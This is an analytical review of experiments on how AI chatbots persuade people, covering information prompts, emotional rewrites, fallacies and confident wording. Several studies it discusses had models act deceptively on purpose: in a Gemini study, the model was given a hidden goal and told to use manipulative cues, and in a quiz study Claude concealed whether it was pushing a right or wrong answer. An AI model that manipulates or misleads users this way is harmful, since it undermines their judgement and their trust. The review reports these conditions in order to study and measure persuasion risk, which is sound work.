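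In the first experiment, the models always argued for the lower fees and against the higher minimum wage. In the second, they argued against whatever view the participant had expressed beforehand. Half the models' conversations used the information prompt, and the rest used a plain request to persuade.

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt made almost no difference on the minimum wage, and on immigration its estimated effects were slightly lower than the plain prompt's. Results varied widely between models. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of people on the model's side, compared with a placebo group. These figures are not comparable with the British ones, which measure movement on a 0-to-100 scale.

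| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

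Chen and colleagues describe the prompt as helping Claude and Grok and hurting GPT. The harm to GPT is better supported than the benefit to the other two. In the first experiment, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 or 1.2 points, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of roughly 1.6. The gains for Claude and Grok are about half that standard error, while GPT-4.1's loss is well over twice as large as it. The second experiment is less precise, partly because its standard errors also reflect how much the effect varied between issues and between sides. But GPT-5's loss in that experiment is more than twice the size of GPT-4.1's in the first.

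In the British study, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o gained more from the information prompt than the older GPT-4o did. The effect of "use information" therefore seems to depend on both the instruction and the model, and it can change sign even between models from the same company.

The choice of issues may also matter. Many Americans have heard the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage for years, while the 707 British positions probably included many that participants had hardly thought about. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that voters are easier to persuade when they receive information about candidates they know less about. Facts may persuade less when listeners already know them. That could explain why the prompt had little effect on average, but not why it cut GPT-5's persuasive effect nearly in half without reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

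To find out what the prompts had changed, Chen and colleagues gave a language model small batches of conversations from different conditions and asked it to suggest what might explain the differences in persuasion. They merged similar suggestions, which left ten strategies. A second model then rated each of 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on all ten, and a research assistant checked 100 of them.

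As expected, the information prompt produced more named sources and numbers. It also produced fewer appeals to moral values in every model, so the prompt changed more than one tactic at once.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-5's conversations also scored exceptionally high for calls to action, such as urging people to ring their state representative that week or sign a petition. Each extra point on the call-to-action rating was associated with a further opinion change of 0.38 on the five-point attitude scale. The corresponding figure for sources and numbers was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

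Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action may explain why GPT-5 did so well under the plain prompt. If so, the largest difference in their table has little to do with facts or emotion. But the experiment left it to the models when to call for action, and they may have done so in response to what participants said. If a participant says "You've convinced me," the chatbot may then suggest signing a petition. Participants also shifted less in conversations where the model rebutted their views, perhaps because people who resist give it more to rebut. The researchers therefore warn against treating these associations as causal effects.

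### Why one prompt gives too little information

A little algebra shows how much is missing. Let ΔF, ΔM and ΔL be the amounts by which a prompt changes the number of facts, the strength of the moral appeals and the length of the messages. Let *f*, *m* and *l* be what one unit of each adds to persuasion. If the effects simply add up, the total effect of the prompt is

*f*ΔF + *m*ΔM + *l*ΔL.

Suppose an information prompt adds ten facts and 100 words, lowers moral appeals by one point on a rating scale and raises persuasion by 2.3 points. These invented figures have many explanations:

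- Each fact adds 0.23 points, and the other changes do nothing.
- Each fact adds 0.33 points, but the loss of moral appeal costs 1 point.
- The facts add nothing, and the extra 100 words account for all 2.3 points.

One prompt gives one equation with three unknowns, and each additional prompt adds another equation. Eight prompts give seven comparisons with a baseline, which in principle is enough to estimate the effects of up to seven features. This requires that the prompts change the features in different proportions and that the effects add up without interactions.

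Researchers would also need to have measured every feature that matters, which is hard. A researcher interested in facts, morality and length would not have recorded calls to action, and Chen and colleagues found them only by searching the conversations without a predefined list. A factorial design partly avoids this problem. For instance, the prompts could ask for each combination of six or twelve facts and 300 or 600 words.

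### Forbidding the model to use facts

Another approach is to forbid a tactic and measure how much less the model persuades people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this with chatbots that argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes of conversation with a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. When Lin and colleagues told the model not to use facts or evidence, it persuaded people less.

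The persuasion lost when a model is forbidden to use facts may overstate what the facts had contributed. Chen and colleagues argue that the ban may make the model worse in general, and that this may account for some of the loss. Their objection is plausible because participants can ask for evidence during a conversation. Suppose someone asks, "How do you know that slower traffic saves lives?" A model that isn't allowed to cite anything has to change the subject or repeat itself. The participant may reasonably conclude that there is no evidence, and think less of the proposal than if she had never asked.

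Telling a model not to make factual claims may also remove much of its reasoning. "Cars travelling at 20 miles an hour stop in a shorter distance, so drivers have more chance of missing a child who runs out" is a good argument, and its first half is a checkable fact. Without factual premises, a model can still appeal to values and feelings, but it can hardly argue that a policy would work. A drop in persuasion under such a ban fits equally well with the view that people respond to good reasoning and the view that they are impressed by anything that sounds like evidence.

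Researchers could test the objection by imposing other bans that restrict the model about as much as the ban on facts does. They could forbid stories in one group and moral appeals in another, and measure how often the model dodged a question in each. If every ban reduced persuasion by about the same amount, the restriction itself would probably be the cause. If only the ban on facts reduced persuasion substantially, and the model dodged questions no more often than under the other bans, the lack of facts would be the better explanation.

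The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that facts matter, while those of Chen and colleagues suggest that asking for more of them often doesn't help. Both could be right if facts have diminishing returns. If the first five facts in a conversation added 6 points of persuasion and the next fifteen added only 1 in total, banning facts would reduce persuasion by 6 points, but asking for fifteen more would raise it by just 1. Chen and colleagues found that models under the plain prompt already mixed factual claims with moral appeals, so their information prompt was asking for more facts from models that already used some.

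### Conspiracy beliefs, with parts of the conversation removed

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand took a similar approach to conspiracy theories in *Just the facts*. Earlier experiments had found that a short conversation with a chatbot about a person's particular reasons for believing in a conspiracy could weaken the belief considerably. To find out which parts of the conversation were responsible, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 people to one of eight versions of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.

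The effect persisted through most of these changes. It still appeared when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, and when they asked people to debate the AI. It also appeared when the AI kept its explanations short, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence failed.

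This design has an advantage over a simple ban, because it removes the facts in one version and the attempt to persuade in another:

| | AI tries to persuade | AI doesn't otherwise try to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| **With counterevidence** | Belief falls | Belief falls |
| **Without counterevidence** | No detectable effect | Not among the reported versions |

On this topic, the effect seems to require evidence but not an open effort to persuade. If the chatbot's insistence or charm had lowered beliefs, the version without counterevidence should have worked to some degree, and the version that only offered information should have done worse. The shorter conversations also worked, which counts against the idea that people give in to sheer length.

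It is less clear how much each of the other features contributes. Eight groups of equal size would have had about 160 people each. Assuming beliefs varied by 20 points after adjustment for where people started, a comparison between two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. So even where belief still fell after a feature was removed, that feature might have contributed several points. Likewise, the null result in the version without counterevidence doesn't rule out a small effect.

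*Just the facts* offers two further pieces of evidence, both weaker than the experiment itself. In a mediation analysis of the persuasive strategies that the researchers identified in the AI's messages, only those based on reasoning significantly mediated the change in belief. However, the AI's use of reasoning within a conversation was not randomized. Participants who said they had been persuaded also overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. But this relies on people knowing why they changed their minds, and most people would rather say that evidence moved them than that a friendly tone did.

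Conspiracy theories are also unusually well suited to persuasion with facts. Whether a government staged an attack is a factual question, and believers often hold specific claims that evidence can answer. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks the state should stay out of private contracts has made no factual error for a chatbot to correct. The AI in these conversations also chose facts that answered the reasons the participant had given. An experiment in which it offered just as many true but irrelevant facts would show whether this relevance, which is part of argument quality, made the conversations persuasive.

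### Telling a model to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested tactics that most people would not consider acceptable, unlike those in the prompts described so far. The researchers ran nine studies at Google DeepMind using Gemini 3 Pro, with a total of 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

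Their definition of manipulation is close to Simon's, but it covers exploiting mental shortcuts and biases as well as misrepresenting information.

Participants began by rating their belief about a topic from 0 to 100. The researchers then put them in one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering*: the model had a hidden goal, and its prompt told it to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it.
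- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had a hidden goal, but its prompt did not direct it to use manipulative cues. It also had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- *Control*: participants didn't talk with the model. They turned over information cards and made their decisions from those.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave a final opinion and made two decisions meant to test whether they would act on it. They first decided whether to commit in principle, then whether to commit money. The researchers wanted the decisions to have real consequences but could not ethically cause serious harm, so the studies measure how manipulation affects fairly low-stakes choices.

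The cards in the control condition also presented one option more favourably than the other, so this is a stricter comparison than a control group given no information. But it does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because the other two groups also had a conversation. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversing with a model moved opinion by about 3 to 3.5 points more than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. If Gemini persuades people more than the cards do, part of its advantage may come from answering their questions.

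Comparing the two kinds of steering is more useful here. Both groups talked with the same model, and it had a hidden goal in both, so the difference shows whether explicit instructions to manipulate have any effect beyond that of the goal. However, if only the non-explicit prompt told the model to avoid deception, the groups differed in honesty as well as in psychological pressure, which could confound the comparison.

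Akbulut and colleagues counted how often manipulative cues appeared in the model's messages under each kind of steering. They call this frequency the model's *propensity* to manipulate. They distinguish it from *efficacy*, which is how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed compared with the control group. If the two were closely correlated, developers could estimate how influential a new model would be by counting cues in its output, without recruiting thousands of people.

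The model produced manipulative behaviour when prompted to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between domains and countries. But how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success, so developers can't rely on counting them.

The cues may still have an effect. Like the models in the American experiments, Gemini may have adapted to the person it was talking to. If it applied more pressure to people who resisted, the participants under the most pressure would also have been the hardest to persuade, which could hide the pressure's effect. Cues may also work in one setting and backfire in another. False urgency might hurry someone into an investment but make a patient suspicious of medical advice. A simple count also gives a mild appeal to guilt the same weight as an outright threat, which weakens any measured relationship between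 cues and outcome.

If the nine studies were the same size and each had three equal groups, there would be about 370 people per group. Assuming the same spread of 20 points, a single study could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more between the two kinds of steering. That is larger than the 2.29-point gap between the information prompt and the basic prompt in the British data. Pooling all nine studies would lower the threshold to about 1.4 points, but if the effect varies by country and domain, the pooled average would be a poor estimate of the effect in any one study.

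Randomly assigning individual cues would remove the problem of a model adapting its tactics to the listener. Every model would have the same hidden goal and the same facts, but half would tell participants, at a preset point in the conversation, that they had to decide today. Any difference in belief or spending between the two groups would then be an effect of the false deadline, including whatever participants inferred from it.

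## Experiments that rewrite the same argument in a more emotional tone

A model told to persuade people with facts or stories still chooses its own argument. Other researchers fix the argument first and ask a model to change only the tone, which produces the counterfactual rewrites described earlier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a finished argument.
2. Ask a language model to make it more or less emotional and keep everything else the same.
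3. Have people compare the two versions, to check that the claim and the reasons survived.
4. Ask readers how much emotion each version stirs in them, as a manipulation check.
5. Compare how convincing readers find the versions.

### Speeches, online debates and sharks

Chen and Eger applied this procedure to English and German arguments from five collections. Three contained parliamentary speeches. One of these had British speeches on five bills, mostly about animal welfare, and the other two had British and German speeches on war, refugees and migration. The fourth collection came from an English-language debate website. The fifth consisted of short German texts arguing for statements such as "sharks can get cancer".

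The researchers took 50 pairs of arguments from each collection. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic but had different content, and the researchers expected one to be more emotional. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of that argument and a more emotional version of the other. Combining originals and rewrites gave 1,000 pairs. Five people, either students or crowd workers, judged each pair. They said which text they found more convincing and which stirred stronger emotions in them, and they could call it a tie.

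Readers compared the original argument and its rewrite with the same second argument, rather than with each other. Someone who sees the same text with and without emotion can guess what the experiment is about, and may answer according to whether she thinks emotion should count. If the original beat the second argument but GPT-4o's less emotional version only tied or lost, the emotion had helped.

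In every collection, the verdict stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of comparisons. In the parliamentary speeches, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. On the debate website, it helped and hurt about equally often, each in around 18% of comparisons. In the German texts about factual statements, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%.

Chen and Eger conclude that in more than half of cases, emotion doesn't influence how convincing people find an argument. That is too strong, because they compare the emotional and calm versions with the same third text, and record a change only when the verdict on which text is more convincing changes. Suppose a reader would rate the third text 6 out of 10, the emotional version of a speech 8 and the calm version 6.5. The calm version is 1.5 points less convincing than the emotional one, but both beat the third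 text, so the result counts as unchanged.

Some of the flips are probably noise, though. All five readers agreed on the more convincing text in only about 10% of pairs, and the experiment had no neutral rewrites for measuring how often verdicts flip when the emotion stays the same. If readers were changing their verdicts at random, emotion would appear to help and hurt equally often, as it did on the debate website. Random changes are a poorer explanation for the results from the parliamentary speeches as a whole and from the German factual texts. They could still explain the results from the German speeches on war and refugees, where 60% of verdicts stayed the same and emotion helped in 20%, leaving about 20% in which it hurt.

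In the manipulation check, readers perceived the intended rise or fall in emotion in all five collections, but some of the changes were tiny. Chen and Eger used a score that is higher the more often readers pick a text as the more emotional one. In the German factual texts, the supposedly emotional originals scored −0.38, below the supposedly calm ones at 0.08. GPT-4o had little emotion to remove from the first group and lowered its score only to −0.46, but it raised the second group's to 0.76. On the debate website, removing emotion made little difference (from −0.06 to −0.18). Readers are unlikely to change their verdict over a change they barely notice, so these comparisons probably inflate the share of unchanged verdicts.

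### When the evidence disappears with the tone

One of the original shark texts includes the best possible evidence that sharks can get cancer, which is that scientists have already found it in them. GPT-4o's emotional version describes sharks as majestic and misunderstood and the disease as cruel, but it leaves out this finding. Chen and Eger present this set of texts as an example of emotion making an argument less convincing, but the missing evidence would explain the result equally well.

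Their example of emotion helping an argument has the opposite problem. A British speech about Ukraine says that a charity "received millions in donations", while the calm version says only that it is "receiving financial contributions". If readers preferred the original, they may have been responding to the size of the donations.

The instructions to GPT-4o partly explain these losses. They required the same stance on the same topic in a similar style and length, but they didn't require the same reasons. Asking for a similar length reduces the risk that readers were reacting to longer texts. The high similarity ratings mentioned earlier suggest that large losses were uncommon, but they don't show whether the rewrites that lost evidence were the ones that changed readers' verdicts.

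### Adding emotion to bad arguments

An emotional text might also make people worse at judging the reasoning, which ratings of convincingness alone would not reveal. To test this, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, started with arguments that contain a known flaw. They took short examples from teaching materials on logic, each of which commits one of five fallacies:

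- generalizing from too few cases
- attacking the speaker instead of the claim
- treating a popular belief as a true one
- assuming that one event caused another because it came first
- using the conclusion as a reason for itself

They first compared eight language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model had to add one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise) by one of four methods. The models were told to change only the wording when using loaded words or vivid language, and to keep the original argument and add one sentence when using imagery or storytelling. Two students then judged a sample of 200 texts on whether the reasoning was still intact and whether the result was coherent. The table gives averages across the eight models.

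| Method | Reasoning preserved | Coherent | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | 87% | 95% | 4.5 |
| Vivid language | 74% | 96% | 8.6 |
| Imagery | 99% | 77% | 19.8 |
| Storytelling | 94% | 87% | 24.5 |

Changing words inside an argument damaged its reasoning more often than adding a sentence did. In one of the paper's examples of loaded words, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist", which covers fewer people. The researchers dropped vivid language for this reason and kept four models that had preserved reasoning well. All four had perfect scores for loaded words and imagery, but the students had judged only about six texts for each combination of model and method, so these scores are weak evidence.

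They also checked only whether the original claim and evidence were still there, so a rewrite could pass even if it added new evidence. In one argument, the speaker claims that paranormal activity is real because they have experienced it. The storytelling version adds that the speaker and some friends explored a haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". This keeps all the original reasoning but gives readers another apparent reason to believe the claim.

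The models' rewrites got higher average ratings for emotion than the originals in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and method. The models were much worse at producing a particular emotion. Raters recognized the intended emotion in 53% of texts with loaded words and 23% of those with imagery.

### Missing a flaw and being convinced by it

In the main experiment, Chen, Greschner and colleagues used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional rewrites. Three native English speakers with some higher education judged each text. They named the fallacy or chose "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and said which emotion they felt most strongly.

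Every text contained a fallacy. The raters, taken together, marked about 91% of the originals as fallacious, compared with 86% of the rewrites. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the rewrites, as measured by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many examples of each fallacy people catch with how often they are right when they name it. The score fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%.

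In the second result, the F1 score also falls when a reader notices that something is wrong but picks the wrong fallacy, such as mistaking a circular argument for a false claim about causes. The 14.5% figure is therefore not the share of readers who missed the flaw because of the emotional wording. The drop from 91% to 86% better measures how often people saw nothing wrong, but the instructions told raters to choose "none" if they spotted a fallacy that wasn't on the list. Many logic guides count an appeal to emotion as a fallacy, and it wasn't on the list, so some raters may have chosen "none" because they noticed the emotional wording and disapproved of it.

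The experiment also included no sound arguments, so we can't tell whether emotion made people worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones or just less willing to call any argument fallacious. Either change would produce the same drop.

The effect on convincingness was much smaller. In the table, convincingness is in standard deviations from each rater's average.

| Version | Naming the fallacy (F1) | Convincingness |
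|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | 0.10 |

On average, the rewrites were about 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Loaded words made the fallacy considerably harder to name but made the texts slightly less convincing. A researcher who used failure to name a fallacy as a measure of persuasion would wrongly conclude that loaded words made the texts more persuasive. The arguments were so bad that 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all". Emotional wording might help more with an argument that readers are inclined to take seriously.

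The two outcomes may still be connected. When raters chose "none", they found the argument about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than average. If failing to see a flaw caused that whole difference, letting five more texts in a hundred pass as sound would raise average convincingness by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the increase the researchers found. But finding an argument convincing may instead have led raters to miss its flaws, since people who already agree with a conclusion probably look less hard for them.

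The researchers checked whether longer texts made a flaw harder to spot by surrounding it with other material. They grouped the rewrites by the number of words added and found that people tended to do better at naming the fallacy when the model had added more (a rank correlation of 0.62). This counts against length as the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the correlation is based on about eight groups, and storytelling, which added the most words, had the lowest F1 score in the table.

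Raters who felt fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies (0.28 and 0.34) than those who felt no emotion (0.44), while those who felt enjoyment did best (0.53). Raters who felt any of these three emotions found the arguments more convincing than unemotional raters did. Chen, Greschner and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness persuade people by making them less critical, while enjoyment makes them more open to a claim without this effect.

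That is possible, but the researchers could not randomly assign what readers felt. An argument about death may be sad and also contain a fallacy that is hard to name. Readers of the same text also agreed on their emotions barely more often than chance. Comparing texts by target emotion would have been a fairer test, since the researchers assigned the targets to the models at random. They used felt emotions because the models so often missed their targets.

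### Decisions with a right answer

Asking people to make a decision shows whether they follow a text and, if the decision has a right answer, whether they were wise to do so. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. For each of 20 people in a row, participants saw a table of facts, such as weekly study time and number of absences, along with GPT-4o's prediction. They then made their own prediction and learned whether it was right.

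One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation of it, written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so differences between these three groups are unlikely to come from the amount of text.

The explanations did not detectably change how often people were right, but participants who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Those who read persuasive explanations followed it nearly as often as the neutral group, while the extremely persuasive style had less effect. In an exploratory analysis, the increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, which explains why following it more often didn't make people more accurate.

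In this experiment, giving people reasons affected them more than making the tone persuasive. People who followed a wrong prediction had not necessarily reasoned badly. If a student studies for several hours a week, has never failed a class and wants to go to university, an explanation that cites these facts gives good grounds for predicting a pass, even if the student failed. GPT-4o was right only about 67% to 76% of the time, so it must have given plausible explanations for many wrong predictions.

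The extremely persuasive style also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen. A smaller share of people outperformed the AI in the two persuasive groups (23% and 24%) than in the neutral group (31%) or the group that saw only the prediction (30%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment does not isolate emotional tone. GPT-4o wrote each explanation from scratch, so the persuasive versions may have cited different facts about a student. Marusich and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison was not "pure" because the extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language. With 80 people in each group, they could also have missed small differences in accuracy.

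### One recommendation in different moral terms

A chatbot can also keep its facts the same and change the values it appeals to. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises the concern that a chatbot that emphasizes pacifism or economic conservatism might steer people's views on government spending without inventing any facts.

The Italian blog beppegrillo.it describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which a chatbot gave people the same recommendation framed to fit their moral values either closely or less well. The researchers based the messages on moral foundations theory, which explains political and social disagreements by the weight people give to values such as fairness and loyalty. According to the blog, people found the matching version more convincing and were willing to pay more for the recommended service,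 and the effect was stronger among those with firmer political views. People also felt that the chatbot understood them better when the framing matched their values, which seemed to explain part of the effect. The blog doesn't name the researchers or give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so this is weak evidence.

An earlier paper in the same journal, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), measured a similar effect using AI-written messages from politicians. People rated messages that matched their own ideology as more persuasive, but the effect was small (standardized coefficient 0.18, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33). When people could divide up $100, those who were one standard deviation more liberal gave about $2 more to a politician whose message appealed to liberal rather than conservative values.

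Like the moral reframing prompt, though, such messages may change the reasons as well as the wording. Suppose a chatbot recommends an insurance policy by telling one person that the policy treats every customer fairly and another that it protects his family. If the second person cares more about his family than about fairness to strangers, he has received a better reason by his own standards, so the extra persuasion may come from the reason's relevance to him rather than from the wording.

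### Convincing texts and changed minds

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a text. In Chen and Eger's comparisons, both arguments supported the same side, so a reader who opposed a bill could pick the better speech in its favour and still oppose the bill. Chen, Greschner and colleagues told raters that the top of the scale meant strongly agreeing with the argument or finding it very compelling, so high ratings may come from people who already agreed. Neither team asked for people's opinions before and after reading, and none of their checks can show whether a text changed anyone's mind.

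In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, researchers made short arguments for nine moral positions, and those suited to a person's moral values shifted stated opinion by about five points. Conservatives responded to arguments based on any of the moral foundations, while liberals responded only to those based on "individualizing" foundations, which concern harm and fairness to individuals. But arguments based on different foundations give different reasons, so the study doesn't show how emotional wording affects opinion.

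Results for short texts may not carry over to conversations either. Unlike a reader of the haunted-hotel story, someone talking to a chatbot can ask what the compelling evidence was, and a weak answer might undo the story's effect. A chatbot could also keep adding emotional pressure over many turns.

Chen and Eger's 250 original pairs also cover far fewer than 250 topics, since the first collection of speeches concerns only five bills and the German factual texts only 25 statements. Their most interesting result is that emotion helped political speeches but hurt arguments about facts. This may be because readers want evidence about whether sharks get cancer but consider feelings relevant to whether a country should take in refugees. But the collections also differ in style and in how much emotion GPT-4o added or removed, and GPT-4o also removed the evidence from at least one factual text.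 Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting a factual and a moral argument about the same subject, such as whether sharks feel pain and whether to ban the trade in their fins.

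## Experiments on confidence and absolutist wording

A speaker can make an argument sound more certain without adding emotion or another reason. Adding "definitely" to "Slower cars injure fewer people" doesn't make the sentence more moving or give further grounds for a lower speed limit. But emotional rewrites can change certainty by accident, since a model that makes a text more urgent may also delete its "perhaps" and "probably". Researchers therefore have to vary certainty separately to measure its effect.

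Some absolutist words also change the claim. In "slower traffic definitely reduces injuries," the word "definitely" only expresses the speaker's confidence. Replacing it with "always" makes the claim stronger, because a single town where injuries rose when traffic slowed would refute it. An experiment that adds both kinds of word therefore changes the content as well as the tone.

### When confidence is evidence

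Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable. Suppose Ana is helping a friend who knows nothing about the questions in a quiz with two possible answers per question. When she says "definitely", she is right 95% of the time, and when she says "I think", 60% of the time. Her friend should rely on her much more when she says "definitely". Ben, however, says "definitely" about every answer and is right 75% of the time, so his confidence carries no information. Anyone who gives his answers more than a 75% chance because he sounds sure is mistaken.

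The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to see confident people as more knowledgeable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this heuristic and findings that confidence can backfire once a speaker's claims turn out to be false. So listeners may trust a confident speaker at first and change their minds if they catch the speaker making a false claim.

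In six studies of human communication, reported in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Demi Oba and Jonah Berger found that some hedges are more persuasive than others. Hedges that implied a higher likelihood, such as "probably" rather than "might", were more persuasive. So were hedges that took a personal perspective, such as "I think", compared with impersonal ones. In both cases, the more persuasive hedge made the speaker seem more confident. A researcher who only counts hedges will miss these differences.

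### Varying confidence and detail separately

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied how confident an AI's response sounded and how much information it contained. In the preregistered experiment, 304 Americans judged 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit forum. Participants rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how likely a claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion. They could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to take a side. They then read a language model's response and set the slider again.

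Each statement had responses at two levels of detail and three levels of confidence:

- *Detail*: a low-detail response had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic. A high-detail response had at least two of each.
- *Confidence*: a hedged response used phrases such as "I'm not sure", and a definitive one used phrases such as "undoubtedly". A plain response had neither.

Every participant saw all six combinations. The AI was always right about factual claims, although participants didn't know this, and it took the participant's side on opinions half the time.

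Wu and colleagues measured two outcomes. A *belief switch* occurs when someone crosses the midpoint of the slider. *Belief shift* is the number of points someone moves towards the AI's position, and it is negative if they move away:

belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if the AI opposes it. Suppose someone gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and the AI says it is false. If she moves to 55%, her belief shift is 15 points and she hasn't switched. If she moves to 40%, her belief shift is 30 points and she has switched.

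More detail raised belief shift by 3.7 points (standard error 1.2) and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. The paper reports the same average shift, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, which must be an error. The averages for the three confidence levels imply that the high-detail figure should be about 14.7.

Confidence had a less regular effect:

| Wording | Average belief shift | Moved away from the AI's position | Influence people said the AI had (0–100) |
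|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Definitive | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

The 17.5% comes from the paper's counts of such cases, which rule out the 45.1% that its text gives for definitive wording.

Plain and definitive responses both shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones. Plain responses also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedged ones, but definitive responses had no significant effect on switching. Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfidence may make a response less persuasive.

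That conclusion needs a direct comparison between plain and definitive wording, but they compared each only with hedged wording. As with the interaction studies that Data Colada criticizes, one significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ. For belief shift, the gap between plain and definitive wording is 2.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which is borderline. The experiment gives much better evidence that hedging reduces persuasion than that definitive wording reduces it.

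The way the researchers produced the texts may also have favoured plain wording. They generated the plain responses first, then had a model rewrite them to sound less or more confident, so the hedged and definitive versions went through an extra round of rewriting. Rewriting twice is meant to solve this problem. If the extra round made the prose clumsier, the plain responses would have had an advantage unrelated to confidence.

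The loss from hedging also doesn't show that tone alone sways people. The hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which partly withdraws the answer. Someone who is less persuaded after reading that is responding sensibly to what the AI claims to know, unless they have reason to think its hedges are meaningless. In this experiment the hedges were meaningless, at least on factual claims, because the AI was right whether it hedged or not. But participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn this.

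Detail and confidence did not interact significantly for either outcome, meaning that the extra facts didn't detectably help more or less when the AI sounded sure. A detailed response with plain wording was the most persuasive combination. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an interaction about as large as the separate effects of detail and confidence, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

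People moved further on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9 points). The published analysis does not test whether confidence mattered more for one type of claim than the other. This question matters when comparing a trivia quiz with a political conversation.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in a preregistered experiment with 1,242 participants, using questions that mostly had verifiable answers. Of the participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 were persuaders, who earned money when their partner chose the answer the persuader had been assigned to promote. Quiz takers either answered alone or chatted with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

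For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. The questions included trivia, short-term forecasts and questions with an invented wrong answer, such as whether New Zealand or "New Tasmania" lies southeast of Australia.

The main outcome was *compliance*, the share of questions on which people chose the answer the persuader was promoting:

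| Persuader's task | Claude | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Promote the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

People often choose the promoted answer without being persuaded, so compliance rates overstate persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Without any influence, they would "comply" on about 70% of questions where the persuader promoted the right answer and 30% of those where it promoted the wrong one, or 50% overall. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised compliance by about 17.5 points and human persuaders raised it by about 10.

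Confidence could matter a great deal here because these questions leave little room for argument. A persuader who says that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* can add a detail about the painting but can hardly prove the claim in a short chat. Yet in this quiz, confidence was poor evidence that an answer was right. Claude had instructions to hide which answer it was promoting, so if it sounded equally sure either way, its confident answers were right only about half the time.

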